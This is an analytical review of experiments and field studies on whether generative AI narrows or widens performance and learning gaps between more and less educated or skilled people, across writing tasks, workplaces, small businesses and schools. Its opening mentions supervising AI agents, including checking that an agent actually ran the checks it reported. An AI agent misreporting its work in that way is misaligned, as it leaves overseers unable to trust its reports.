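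A good score on a knowledge test is therefore modest evidence that someone will work well with a chatbot, and a high self-rating is hardly evidence. Neither is much evidence of how well someone would supervise an AI agent. Verí found no established test of individuals that covers all the skills this takes, such as limiting what the agent may change, noticing when its plan no longer makes sense and confirming that it ran the checks it reported.

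## Controlled experiments on education, skill and performance with AI

Randomized experiments can measure how well people work with a chatbot, while tests of AI knowledge only give a hint. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 444 college-educated professionals did mid-level writing tasks. Access to ChatGPT raised the quality of the writing by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83 standard deviations. People who wrote worse without AI gained more. Later studies of management consultants, programmers and customer-support staff found a similar pattern.

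These studies compared people within one occupation, where employers have picked staff who resemble each other, so the results may not hold between college graduates and people who left education after high school. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that computers reduced inequality between people of different cognitive ability but increased it between people of different education. Chatbots could do the same if they help the weaker writers within an occupation but leave people without degrees further behind.

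### The same task for people with more and less education

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 experiment with 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45, recruited through survey companies. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school but had completed less than half of any degree or vocational course after it. The 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half of such a degree or course, and 71% had finished it.

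Each participant had to answer an email from an imaginary boss. In one version, the boss runs a burger delivery business and wants to know why customers of the North branch complain about delays. The boss asks whether the delivery platform is at fault, whether North has more orders than the South branch, what else might matter and what to do. An attached report shows that North's kitchen takes 29 minutes to prepare an order and South's takes 18, while couriers need about the same time at both. North's two grill cooks have worked there for two weeks on average, and South's for four months. A good reply connects these facts and suggests a practical fix, such as training the new cooks.

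About half of the participants could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant already had the report but not the boss's email, so people had to tell it what the boss wanted to know. They could earn vouchers worth up to about 15 hours of minimum-wage pay, depending on performance.

Another OpenAI model marked the replies out of ten, with two thirds of the marks for content and one third for writing. Two economics students also marked 117 replies, without knowing who had used AI, and their average marks correlated at 0.95 with the model's. In the table, zero is the average score of less educated people without AI, and the unit is the standard deviation of that group's scores.

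| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Gain from AI | 1.242 | 0.834 | |
| Found the main cause, without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15 points |
| Found the main cause, with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4 points |
| Minutes taken, without AI | 10.7 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| Minutes taken, with AI | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0.8 |

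AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people. Less educated people with the assistant did much better than more educated people without it. The gap narrowed in both content and writing, so the assistant did more than improve people's prose. The gap in speed did not narrow. The more educated group saved slightly more time, though that difference could be due to chance.

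The three-quarters figure is imprecise. The estimated reduction is 0.408 standard deviations, with a margin of error spanning about 0.17 to 0.65, so AI may have closed anywhere from a third of the gap to all of it. The remaining gap of 0.139 standard deviations could be due to chance.

The maximum score could have exaggerated how much AI narrowed the gap between the groups. With AI, 21% of the more educated group and 13% of the less educated group scored at least 9.75 out of 10, and the scale could not record any further improvement. But an independent researcher also had a model rank the replies against one another, a method with no maximum score, and the gap narrowed by a similar amount.

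Cruces and colleagues chose a task on which education would matter, and piloted it to make sure that less educated people would find it hard but could finish it without help. The experiment therefore shows that AI can close most of an education gap, but not how large such gaps are in people's usual work.

### How the two groups used the assistant

Of the people offered the assistant, 81% of the less educated and 86% of the more educated used it. People in both groups sent about three messages each and asked for help with about 61% of the task, measured by the marks given to each of the boss's questions and to the proposed solution.

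The two groups were equally good at asking the AI about everything the boss had asked, which probably explains much of the levelling. This was the habit most closely linked to a high score. The share of the task that users asked about accounts, by itself, for 42% of the variation in their scores. How specific their first message was and how they organized the conversation account for 15%, and detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem account for about 10%. These figures overlap, and they describe associations.

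They may have learned that habit from a short tutorial minutes earlier. Everyone with access to the assistant saw the tutorial, which suggested giving it the entire instructions and asking it to solve the task. A practice exercise also showed them that the assistant could not answer until they gave it the question. The experiment therefore measured the effect of AI together with a little training, and the gap might be larger among people who use a chatbot without training.

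More educated people used the assistant somewhat differently. Their instructions for reasoning were 0.174 standard deviations more detailed, and 22% of them developed the task over several messages, compared with 14% of less educated people. They were less likely to submit a reply written entirely by AI (60% versus 70%) and more likely to mix AI text with their own writing.

Cruces and colleagues suggest that these differences help explain why a gap remained. That is plausible for the instructions, but their figures give little support to the idea that mixing in one's own writing helped. On this task, people who pasted in the assistant's text unchanged scored at least as well on average as people who combined it with their own, and better than people who paraphrased it.

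The figures on prompting are the least settled part of the study by Cruces and colleagues. In the March 2026 version, they reported that more educated people gave more detailed instructions for drafting the reply, by 0.145 standard deviations. In the May 2026 version, the difference was 0.066 standard deviations and could be due to chance. All the chat measures together explained 52% of the variation in scores in the March version and 49% in the May version. The main results on performance did not change. A language model classified the conversations, and small differences between the groups may depend on how it did so.

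### What people could do once the assistant was gone

Someone who pastes in a good answer may not understand it, so the researchers tested people's understanding without the assistant after they had submitted their replies. The boss then appeared in person, said he or she had not read the email, and asked for a quick summary of the cause before a meeting. Two multiple-choice questions about the report followed.

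Among people who had never had the assistant, the more educated scored 0.300 standard deviations higher on this follow-up. Having had the assistant raised less educated people's scores by 0.171 and more educated people's by 0.071, though the second gain could be due to chance. This left a gap of 0.200. AI use did not leave either group worse off on average, but it narrowed the gap far less when people had to answer without the assistant than when they could use it.

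The gain came entirely from the question about the cause, and people who had used AI may have just remembered the explanation that the assistant gave them a few minutes before. Their multiple-choice scores were slightly lower than those of people who had not used it, though the difference was within random error. The follow-up included no new problem to solve, so it cannot show whether the less educated group became better at this kind of work. Cruces and colleagues are careful to call the effect "carry over" instead of learning.

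The May version shows the danger of over-reliance more clearly by comparing people with access to the assistant according to how much of the task they asked about and how long they spent on it. Among those who asked about a lot, the quick and the slow workers wrote similarly good email replies (1.97 and 1.88). On the follow-up, the slow workers scored 0.73 and the quick ones 0.07, so an employer could not have told from the emails alone who understood the problem.

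The researchers did not assign people to work quickly or slowly, and those who took their time may already have been more conscientious. The difference persisted after adjusting for education, age, gender and work experience, but none of these measures conscientiousness. Telling people to slow down might therefore help less than the comparison suggests.

### Who did not take part

Participants had to use a personal computer. The survey companies invited 74,449 people, of whom 3,002 opened the experiment, but 557 of those used another device and could not continue. The researchers report that this requirement excluded less educated people slightly more often. The requirement matters because access to a laptop rises with social status, while most people have a smartphone.

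The invitations also went only to people who had finished high school. The less educated participants were no older than 45, had a computer, belonged to an online survey panel and were willing to do a demanding writing task. 68% of them had used AI before the experiment. They were much better placed to use AI than an older person with little schooling who has never used a chatbot.

The direction of this bias is unclear. People with less schooling than these participants would probably have done worse without AI, leaving more room for improvement, but they might also have had more trouble reading the report, explaining the task and pasting the answer. The experiment provides good evidence about adults with a high school diploma and basic digital skills, but hardly any about the groups that literacy programmes find hardest to reach.

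### A British experiment with little gap to close

An earlier experiment, run in July 2023 and reported in *No Great Equalizer*, appears to contradict the Argentine one. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) encouraged 504 British adults to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told another 537 not to use any AI. Participants improved a badly written, hostile email about a dispute at work, judged which of two essays on universal basic income was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law school entrance test.

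ChatGPT improved scores on all three, by 0.41 to 0.92 standard deviations, and people finished sooner. It helped graduates and non-graduates by about the same amount.

| Task, scored from 1 to 5 | Graduates' lead without AI | Graduates' lead with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Judging two essays | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Comprehension | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Without AI, the graduates' lead in the British study was only about 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, less than half of the education gap in Argentina. Cruces and colleagues describe the British study as one where education made no difference without AI. That is nearly right, because only the lead on the comprehension task was hard to explain by chance, and even that result was weak. The two experiments' findings are compatible, since AI mostly closed a substantial education gap in the Argentine one and apparently did not create a gap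 in the British one, where hardly any existed.

The British result is also much less certain than the title *No Great Equalizer* suggests. Only 213 participants had no degree, and the margin of error for each of the three tasks is wide enough that AI could have eliminated the graduates' lead or more than doubled it. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account by the spring of 2023, when only 16% of the British adults YouGov asked had one, so the non-graduates were probably unusually interested in technology.

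The gains differed more clearly by age. On the comprehension task, the group encouraged to use ChatGPT scored 1.47 points higher among people aged 35 or under, but only 0.97 higher among people over 50. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that younger workers are better placed to benefit from the technology.

Their figures suggest a simpler explanation, that older people gained less mainly because fewer of them used ChatGPT, and those who did use it benefited almost as much as younger users. When encouraged to use ChatGPT for this task, 81% of the younger people did so, but only 50% of the older ones. Dividing each group's gain by the extra share of people who used ChatGPT gives about two points per user at either age. On the email task, the same calculation gives about 1.4 points for younger users and 1.2 for older ones. These estimates are rough because they rely on people's own reports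 of whether they used AI.

About 70% of participants in the British study used a mobile device, and they scored practically the same on the email and the essays as people on computers. They did slightly worse on the comprehension task, with or without AI.

### Experiments in which the skilled gained more

In some other studies, AI has helped skilled people more, or at least left them well ahead. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, measured what people learned rather than the work they handed in. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use textbooks, videos and anything else except AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI but with one page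 of notes.

The ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the other group 48%. Students with better grades or more prior knowledge of the subject did not gain noticeably more than others. Students gained most if they had more of what Anand and Idan call "AI Interaction Competence", the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them. Beginners could gain a lot, but only if they had this skill.

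This would be important evidence for teaching AI literacy if it were clear what the skill measure captured. Anand and Idan list it among the self-ratings in their opening survey, but later write that they inferred it from students' behaviour, and describe no test that would have let them do so. A self-rating would be a weak basis for the conclusion, because people's ratings of their own AI literacy have borne little relation to their test scores in other studies. The measure also correlated at 0.46 with students' scores on the first exam, so it partly reflected what they already knew about the subject.

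Uneven dropout is another problem. Twenty students left the group without AI before the final exam, compared with nine in the ChatGPT group. If the least motivated students left, the comparison understates the benefit of ChatGPT, because the students who remained without AI were a stronger group. The comparison could also overstate the benefit if good students left because they thought the restriction wasted their time.

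Some beginners in the ChatGPT group also received a list of topics to study, in a sensible order. They averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT alone, and the benefit was largest for those with the least interaction skill. Both results fall just short of statistical significance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference (37%). If the first result is real, these beginners mainly needed to know what to ask about, and the list could provide that without any lesson in prompting.

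Esade's *When generative AI increases inequality* summarizes an experiment by Antonio Roldán at a university debating competition, where a random selection of students could use ChatGPT to prepare for a series of one-on-one debates. According to Cruces and colleagues, Roldán found that higher-ability students gained more. They consider this consistent with differences in how well people get value from AI. It might equally reflect debating skill, since a student with excellent notes from ChatGPT still has to choose the right point and answer unexpected arguments.

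The third study, *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025), followed 36 graduate students through a term of an ordinary university course. They ranged from computer scientists to people from business with little programming experience. The students used Python code to analyse data on video games, with help from Google's Gemini. They cleaned the data, explored it, built a simple predictive model and presented their findings. The researchers had checked that Gemini could not complete the assignments from a few obvious instructions.

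Students with more technical experience did better on this homework. Students' self-rated AI familiarity and communication skills did not predict success. In more than 7,000 logged actions, experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used AI to improve their plans, for instance by asking for a better chart. Beginners used it more to fix immediate problems, such as error messages.

Ma and colleagues reasonably conclude that AI does not fully close the experience gap. But every student could use AI for the homework, so the study cannot show whether the gap would have been larger without it. Without AI, a programming course would probably leave business students much further behind. The study also found no effect of AI familiarity, but with only 36 students, this is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't matter.

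Technical experience gave students no clear advantage in a first in-class exercise, where they had about 15 minutes for each task, and became important only when they had days to work. Ma and colleagues suggest that time limits may hide the effect of experience, because people have little time to do more than accept a reasonable first attempt. The Argentine participants spent about ten minutes on their emails. With a whole afternoon, the more educated might have improved on the assistant's draft, and the remaining gap could have been larger.

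### When AI levels performance and when it does not

The studies differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single cause, but the differences form a pattern.

| Study | What researchers judged | Could people hand in the AI's work? | Who did better or gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues | A written reply to a boss | Yes | Less educated people gained more |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Three short written tasks | Yes | Graduates and non-graduates gained about equally |
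| Anand and Idan | An exam without AI | No | People with more interaction skill gained more |
| Roldán's experiment | Performance in live debates | No | Higher-ability students gained more |
| Ma and colleagues | Data analysis over several weeks | Partly | Technically experienced students did better |

AI narrows performance gaps most when people can submit its output as the finished product. Two people who submit the same text get the same mark, whatever their education. The Argentine experiment is the clearest example, because the gap between the same participants widened again when they had to explain the problem themselves. In the Texas exam and the debates, people could use AI only to prepare, and how much they benefited depended on how much they understood and remembered.

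Pasting AI output works only if the output is good or the user can tell that it isn't. In the burger task, anyone who suspects a mistake can check the answer against a one-page report. Mistakes are harder for a beginner in data analysis to spot, because code can run the wrong analysis without producing an error message. Open-ended advice may be even harder to judge. In Kenya, a chatbot's business advice helped owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling. The difficulty of spotting mistakes is a plausible explanation for these results, but it is untested because none of the experiments in the table deliberately varied it.

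The essay task in Britain gives it some indirect support. The task had no right answer and was awkward to explain to ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised scores least on this task and made them more unequal, whereas it reduced their relative spread on the other two. The increase in inequality was not related to people's education, so some other difference between them must have produced it.

The size of the starting gap limits how much AI can narrow it. In Argentina, AI could remove about 0.4 standard deviations of difference because the gap without AI was at least that large. Where everyone does about equally well without AI, it can only leave them equal or create a new gap. A finding that AI "reduces inequality" therefore depends partly on which task the researchers chose.

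Technical experience seems to matter when the job has many steps and the user has to decide what comes next. Someone who has never cleaned a dataset doesn't know that duplicates are a problem, and so doesn't ask Gemini to look for them. The tenant who has never heard of a limit on rent increases has the same difficulty. The Argentine participants didn't, because the boss's email listed the questions.

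For AI literacy programmes, this distinction between tasks is more important than the disagreement over whether AI is "an equalizer". A short introduction may be enough for letters, summaries and forms, where the request is clear and the answer is easy to check. For work that requires planning and judgement, the Texas and data analysis studies suggest that knowledge of the subject matters a lot, and a course about AI may not teach it.

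The experiments in which AI narrowed performance gaps compared people doing the same task. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that such experiments reveal little about inequality between people in different occupations, and even less about cases where AI replaces a worker. An office assistant and a cleaner might gain equally from AI on the burger task, but only the office assistant answers emails like that at work.

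### Whether stronger models reduce the need for skill

The models in these experiments are now old. The British participants used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and companies have since released much stronger models than GPT-4.1 or the version of Gemini that the students used in early 2025. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the ability to catch them should matter less.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI gets a share *a* of cases right, and the user notices and fixes a share *c* of its mistakes. The share of cases that end up right is

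share right = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

In Argentina, about 65% of more educated people and 50% of less educated people found the main cause without AI. In a hypothetical example, the more educated group would catch 60% of an AI's mistakes and the less educated group 30%.

| The AI is right in | More educated, final result | Less educated, final result | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of cases | 76% | 58% | 18 |
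| 50% of cases | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| 80% of cases | 92% | 86% | 6 |
| 95% of cases | 98% | 96.5% | 1.5 |

An AI that is right 40% of the time helps both groups but widens the gap, because results depend heavily on catching its mistakes. One that is right 80% of the time narrows the gap to 6 points, close to the 4 points in the Argentine experiment. At 95%, education makes little difference to the results. The same difference in skill can therefore produce a wider or narrower gap, depending on how accurate the model is on the task.

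Better products could also reduce the skill needed to write prompts. The Argentine participants had to give the assistant their boss's questions because it couldn't see them. An assistant with access to the inbox would already have the email, so people who forgot to include that context would not be at a disadvantage.

Skill will probably still matter as models improve. People give better models harder work, which moves them back up the table. A user whose AI is right 95% of the time may also stop checking its answers, and a rare mistake in a tax return or a medical question can have serious consequences. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, replacing a vague prompt with a detailed one helped more than switching to a much larger model.

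The effect on inequality may reverse as models improve. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, built a mathematical model in which workers either do each task themselves or leave it to the technology. In many cases they examined, inequality first fell and then rose as the technology improved. The outcome depends on how good the technology is compared with the workers, and on whether workers who are good at one task also tend to be good at the others.

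For example, suppose a job consists of writing and dealing with customers, and a worker's output is the sum of their scores for the two. A graduate scores 6 for writing and 4 with customers, and a colleague without a degree scores 2 and 6, so their totals are 10 and 8. An AI that writes at level 4 raises the colleague's total to 10, which closes the gap. An AI that writes at level 6 raises it to 12, which puts the colleague ahead because the graduate stays at 10. But if the graduate scored 7 with customers, the totals would start at 13 and 8, and the better AI would bring them to 13 and 12. The graduate would stay ahead by being better with customers, which the AI doesn't help with.

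## Field studies at work, in small businesses and in schools

In the controlled experiments, researchers chose the task and gave people the assistant to use. At work and in school, people decide whether to use AI, when, and for what. So even if a tool helps two people equally on the same task, it can help one of them far more over a year.

Suppose a chatbot halves the time a task takes. If 80% of the staff in an office use it for tasks that fill a fifth of their week, it saves 8% of the office's total working time. If 40% of the staff in a warehouse use it for tasks that fill a twentieth of their week, it saves 1%. The Argentine experiment could not measure such differences between workplaces, because everyone had the same email to answer. Field studies can, though researchers have less control over other conditions.

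### Support agents and software developers

In the best-known workplace study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. According to Cruces and colleagues, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34% more, while the most experienced agents gained little.

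*Verified, not generated* (2026) explains that the assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents and passed their methods on to beginners. If a customer's software stops working after an update, for example, an agent with three years in the job knows which question to ask first, whereas a new agent might search the manual for ten minutes. If the assistant suggests the question in words that have worked before, the new agent only has to send it. The experienced agent gets the same suggestion but already knew what to ask.

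Gains of this kind quickly narrow the gap between new and experienced workers. If a new agent resolves two issues an hour and a veteran resolves three, a one-third improvement for the new agent alone cuts the gap from one issue an hour to a third of an issue. A study of online sales agents by Liao and colleagues, which *Verified, not generated* also cites, found that inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones.

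*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that an AI assistant's suggestions disrupted the workflows of the best agents. Overall, the assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but the researchers detected no fall in repeat contacts. Counting issues resolved per hour may therefore overstate how many stay resolved.

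Software development shows the opposite pattern. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers to open-source Python projects. They trained a program to recognize AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. They then compared each American developer's output at different times.

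Moving from no AI use to that 29% average was associated with 3.6% more contributions per quarter. The increase was 6.2% among experienced developers, but there was no clear increase among early-career developers, even though the newest developers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%. A survey that measured only adoption would therefore have wrongly suggested that early-career developers gained more from AI.

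Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. Beginners may also learn less when AI does the work. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describe a study by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had an AI assistant did substantially worse when later tested without it.

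The evidence on developers is weaker than the evidence on support agents. A deadline may lead a developer to use more AI and also to make more contributions, without the AI causing the increase. Counting contributions also ignores their quality, so a beginner who wrote better code in the same number of contributions would show no gain. If the program that detects AI use makes more errors on beginners' code, the results would hide some of their benefit, because such errors tend to make the estimated effect of AI too small. The data stop at the end of 2024, and coding tools have improved greatly since. Beginners may now gain more, or experienced developers may have pulled further ahead by handing whole projects to AI.

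Still, the two results are compatible. The support assistant offered tested answers to a narrow range of problems, whereas a developer using a general coding tool has to work out whether its code suits the project. Neither study compared people by education, and a new support agent may well have a degree.

### Danish workplaces

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The surveys covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including teachers, accountants, office clerks and software developers. The second survey, in late 2024, had about 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces.

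*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, an earlier study using Danish survey data, compared men and women within each occupation and found that the share who had tried ChatGPT at work was 16 points lower among women. The gap existed even between coworkers with similar tasks. By the second survey, many employers were encouraging staff to use chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers' efforts narrowed demographic gaps in use. The Digital Insider's *Are AI chatbots really changing the world of work?* reports that encouragement was associated with a rise in use from 47% to 83% and a noticeably smaller gap between men and women, especially where employers also provided training.

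In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, their March 2026 update, Humlum and Vestergaard compared people of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

These policies were not randomly assigned, and Humlum and Vestergaard call the comparison descriptive. Employers may encourage chatbots because their staff already like them. But the firms' age, size, productivity and other recorded features explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so many similar firms made different choices. An experiment that offered Microsoft's Copilot assistant at random also suggests that employers matter. In that experiment, Dillon and colleagues found that average use ranged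 from 6.3% in one firm to 75% in another, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025).

The gap between men and women narrows partly because overall use is so high. If 93% of a workforce that is half women has used a chatbot, the gap cannot exceed 14 points, even if men and women use it very differently. The gap in daily use could be larger, since only 28% used chatbots daily even where employers did all three things. The result is also little guide to class differences, because the survey did not include cleaners or warehouse workers. Employers whose staff have no computer at work have little chatbot use to encourage.

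Training was associated with smaller reported benefits when employers did not also encourage use. Humlum and Vestergaard think some of these courses aimed more to prevent misuse than to raise productivity, so whether a worker has had training is a poor measure of what they have learned.

Despite all this use, pay and hours barely changed. The researchers compared how the earnings of chatbot users and similar non-users changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The 2025 version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 1% (FlowingData, 2025). The 2026 version rules out only effects larger than 2%, two years after the release. There was no measurable effect even among people who used chatbots daily or said they had gained a lot.

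That is less surprising given how little time the chatbots saved. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* reports that Danish users put the saving at about 2.8% of their working hours. If pay had risen in proportion, it would have increased by about 3%, so the findings suggest that workers did not receive the whole benefit as higher pay. Most users (85%) said they spent at least some of the saved time on other job tasks.

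Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, most often into IT support and office work. These jobs do not require formal qualifications, so AI might be helping people get work that their schooling would once have ruled out. Users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers did. Chatbots may not be the reason, because people often switch jobs for better pay and ambitious people may be quicker to try chatbots. The switchers were too few to raise average earnings.

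### Business advice in Kenya

Small business owners have no employer to choose a tool for them or check how they use it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, giving some of them a GPT-4-based assistant that offered business advice (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024).

The published version of the study found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If the groups were the same size, these effects would average out to a gain of about 2.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The difference between the groups is more certain than the gain among strong performers. The researchers compared each group with similar owners who had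 no assistant, so the difference isn't explained by strong businesses staying strong.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it. Suppose the assistant's advice to a café owner is to cut prices, advertise more, and find a cheaper supplier. All three are reasonable in general, but an owner who earns very little on each meal could lose money by cutting prices, even if more customers come. To choose well, the owner has to know facts about the café that the assistant doesn't have, and understand why they matter.

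A lesson in prompting would therefore not have solved the problem, since struggling owners already got advice as good as anyone else's. A course in judging advice might help more, but only if they lacked judgement, and they may have lacked money instead. An owner with savings can buy better equipment, while one without may have to choose whatever costs nothing up front. In that case, a loan might do more good than any course. The trial shows that the choice of advice mattered, but not why owners chose differently.

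*Verified, not generated* offers a general explanation for the conflicting field results. It proposes that AI narrows performance gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output is reliably good, and that it widens gaps or does harm when users must decide what to accept. The support agents fit the first description and the Kenyan business owners the second. The explanation is promising but not yet well tested, because it came after most of the results it covers and the studies differ in many other ways.

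### Pupils and students

Far more studies cover education than small businesses, but few are reliable. A November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University drew on a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52 met the team's standard for testing cause and effect. Weak designs were as much of a problem as a shortage of trials. Of the 868 papers added since the team's previous review, 201 reported a randomized experiment or a close substitute, but only 32 passed. (A language model did the first screening and may have discarded some good papers.) In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Education Week's report on the review, Schwartz (2026) stresses that almost all the findings come with caveats.

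Walker and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce their work, though neither use has consistent effects. They found little new evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality in education.

Neither counts of positive studies nor a sound average can fill that gap, because they don't show which pupils gained. The economist David Deming read 75 studies and classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he argues that researchers are probably not hiding bad results, because 9 of the 14 studies that had registered their plans in advance were also positive, about the same share. With only 14 studies, however, chance alone could easily shift that share by 20 percentage points. Summaries of this literature may also be unreliable. *39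 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pooled other studies' results. All 39 were positive, and the audit found serious flaws in them.

Many students use AI to skip practice when unsupervised. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work Walker's team includes, analysed 3.2 million interactions with an American maths platform before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. When unsupervised, older students began to spend less time on the word problems. In supervised tests, their odds of getting such problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. For a student who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of answering correctly, that means a fall to 43%.

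In a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 Turkish high school students, those who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot got better marks during practice. On an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers largely avoided this harm.

Several trials report whether stronger or weaker students gained more. The figures for Sierra Leone, Taiwan and the European students come from Walker's review.

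| Students | What the researchers compared | Average effect on learning | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini in half of maths lessons, against ordinary lessons | +0.26 standard deviations | Pupils who were already better at maths gained more |
| 770 high school students in Taiwan | An AI tutor that adapted the order of exercises, against the same tutor with a fixed order | +0.15 | Beginners and students at lower-tier schools gained more |
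| 211 students at an American college | Free use of AI while studying a new topic, against no AI | +0.27 | Students with better grades and admission test scores tended to gain more |
| University students in Germany and the Netherlands | Free use of ChatGPT while learning Python, against no AI | None overall | Students with little prior knowledge fell further behind |

In three of the four trials, AI favoured students who were already ahead. The exception was the Taiwan trial, the only one in which both groups had AI. Its software chose the next exercise, so students did not have to know what they needed to practise. This fits the idea that AI makes outcomes more equal when it takes over decisions that weaker users find difficult, but it doesn't show that either version of the software would have narrowed the gap compared with ordinary teaching.

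The trial in Sierra Leone is a warning against expecting good supervision to solve the problem. Contractor and Reyes describe it as a preregistered trial that assigned 48 classrooms by lot, for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results. The average gain was large by the standards of education research, where Contractor and Reyes cite a typical effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Yet the stronger pupils gained more. Weaker pupils may still have learned more than they would have otherwise, in which case the programme would have helped them and widened the gap at once. (The team that ran the trial included Google, which makes Gemini.)

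The American result is the least certain of the four on this point. Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment at Middlebury College, where even the weakest participants were probably strong students by national standards. With 211 people divided into four ability groups, each group also had only about 25 people with AI and 25 without.

The students' conversation logs do suggest how a gap could arise. About half of the students who used AI mostly worked with it, for instance by asking it to explain concepts, and about a third mostly had it do the work for them. Working with AI was associated with test gains that lasted a week. Students who had AI do the work wrote better essays that day, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote without it. The students chose how to use AI themselves, so motivation may explain part of the difference.

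For pupils in poor countries, getting supervised time with a chatbot may matter more than how they use it. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues tested after-school English tutoring in Nigeria for the World Bank. First-year senior secondary students at nine public schools in Benin City attended twelve 90-minute sessions in computer labs over six weeks. They used Microsoft's Copilot on curriculum topics, with teachers guiding them. Students in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis and reproduced every result.

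That result contrasts with those from the free home computers in Romania and California, which either had no effect on grades or lowered them. The Nigerian pupils had a timetable and a teacher as well as a computer, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of 18 extra hours of guided study. The test covered knowledge of AI and digital skills as well as English, and pupils who had spent six weeks using a chatbot would naturally do better on the AI and digital parts.

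Only 52% of the eligible students expressed interest, and the researchers chose participants from that group by lottery, so the result is good evidence about volunteers. If the rest included the students who were furthest behind or had jobs after school, an optional programme could raise average scores without reaching those who most needed help.

AI can also affect pupils through their teachers, and two trials of this in Walker's review had opposite effects. In Türkiye, Sungu and colleagues gave secondary school teachers a general GPT-4o chatbot for planning lessons and other work. The teachers mostly had it write materials, which they used with few changes. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been performing below average. Pupils' motivation also dropped, even though nobody had told them about the chatbot.

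In the United States, Wang and colleagues tested a tool that suggested what an expert tutor might say next during a live maths session. The trial covered 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils at schools with many low-income families. The tool raised pupils' mastery of lesson topics, most of all for pupils whose tutors were less experienced or lower-rated. Like the customer-support assistant, it gave beginners an expert's wording when they needed it. The Turkish chatbot left teachers to judge the quality of a whole lesson, which is hardest for the teachers who most need help. This may explain why the results differed, but the trials also differed in country, tool and kind of teaching, and the explanation remains untested.

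## How gaps in use and gains could change incomes

AI can help less educated people more on a given task and still leave them further behind as a group, because fewer of them use it. A group's average gain depends on both:

average gain = adoption × gain per user

In the Argentine experiment, AI raised less educated people's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and more educated people's by 0.834. In the US Census survey, 41.9% of respondents with no college lived in a household that used AI, compared with 70.6% of those with a bachelor's degree. Multiplying each group's adoption rate by its gain gives an average gain of 0.520 for the less educated group and 0.589 for the more educated group. Graduates who use AI gain less, but more of them use it, so the gap between the two groups' scores would grow from 0.548 to about 0.616. If everyone used AI, the gap would fall to 0.140.

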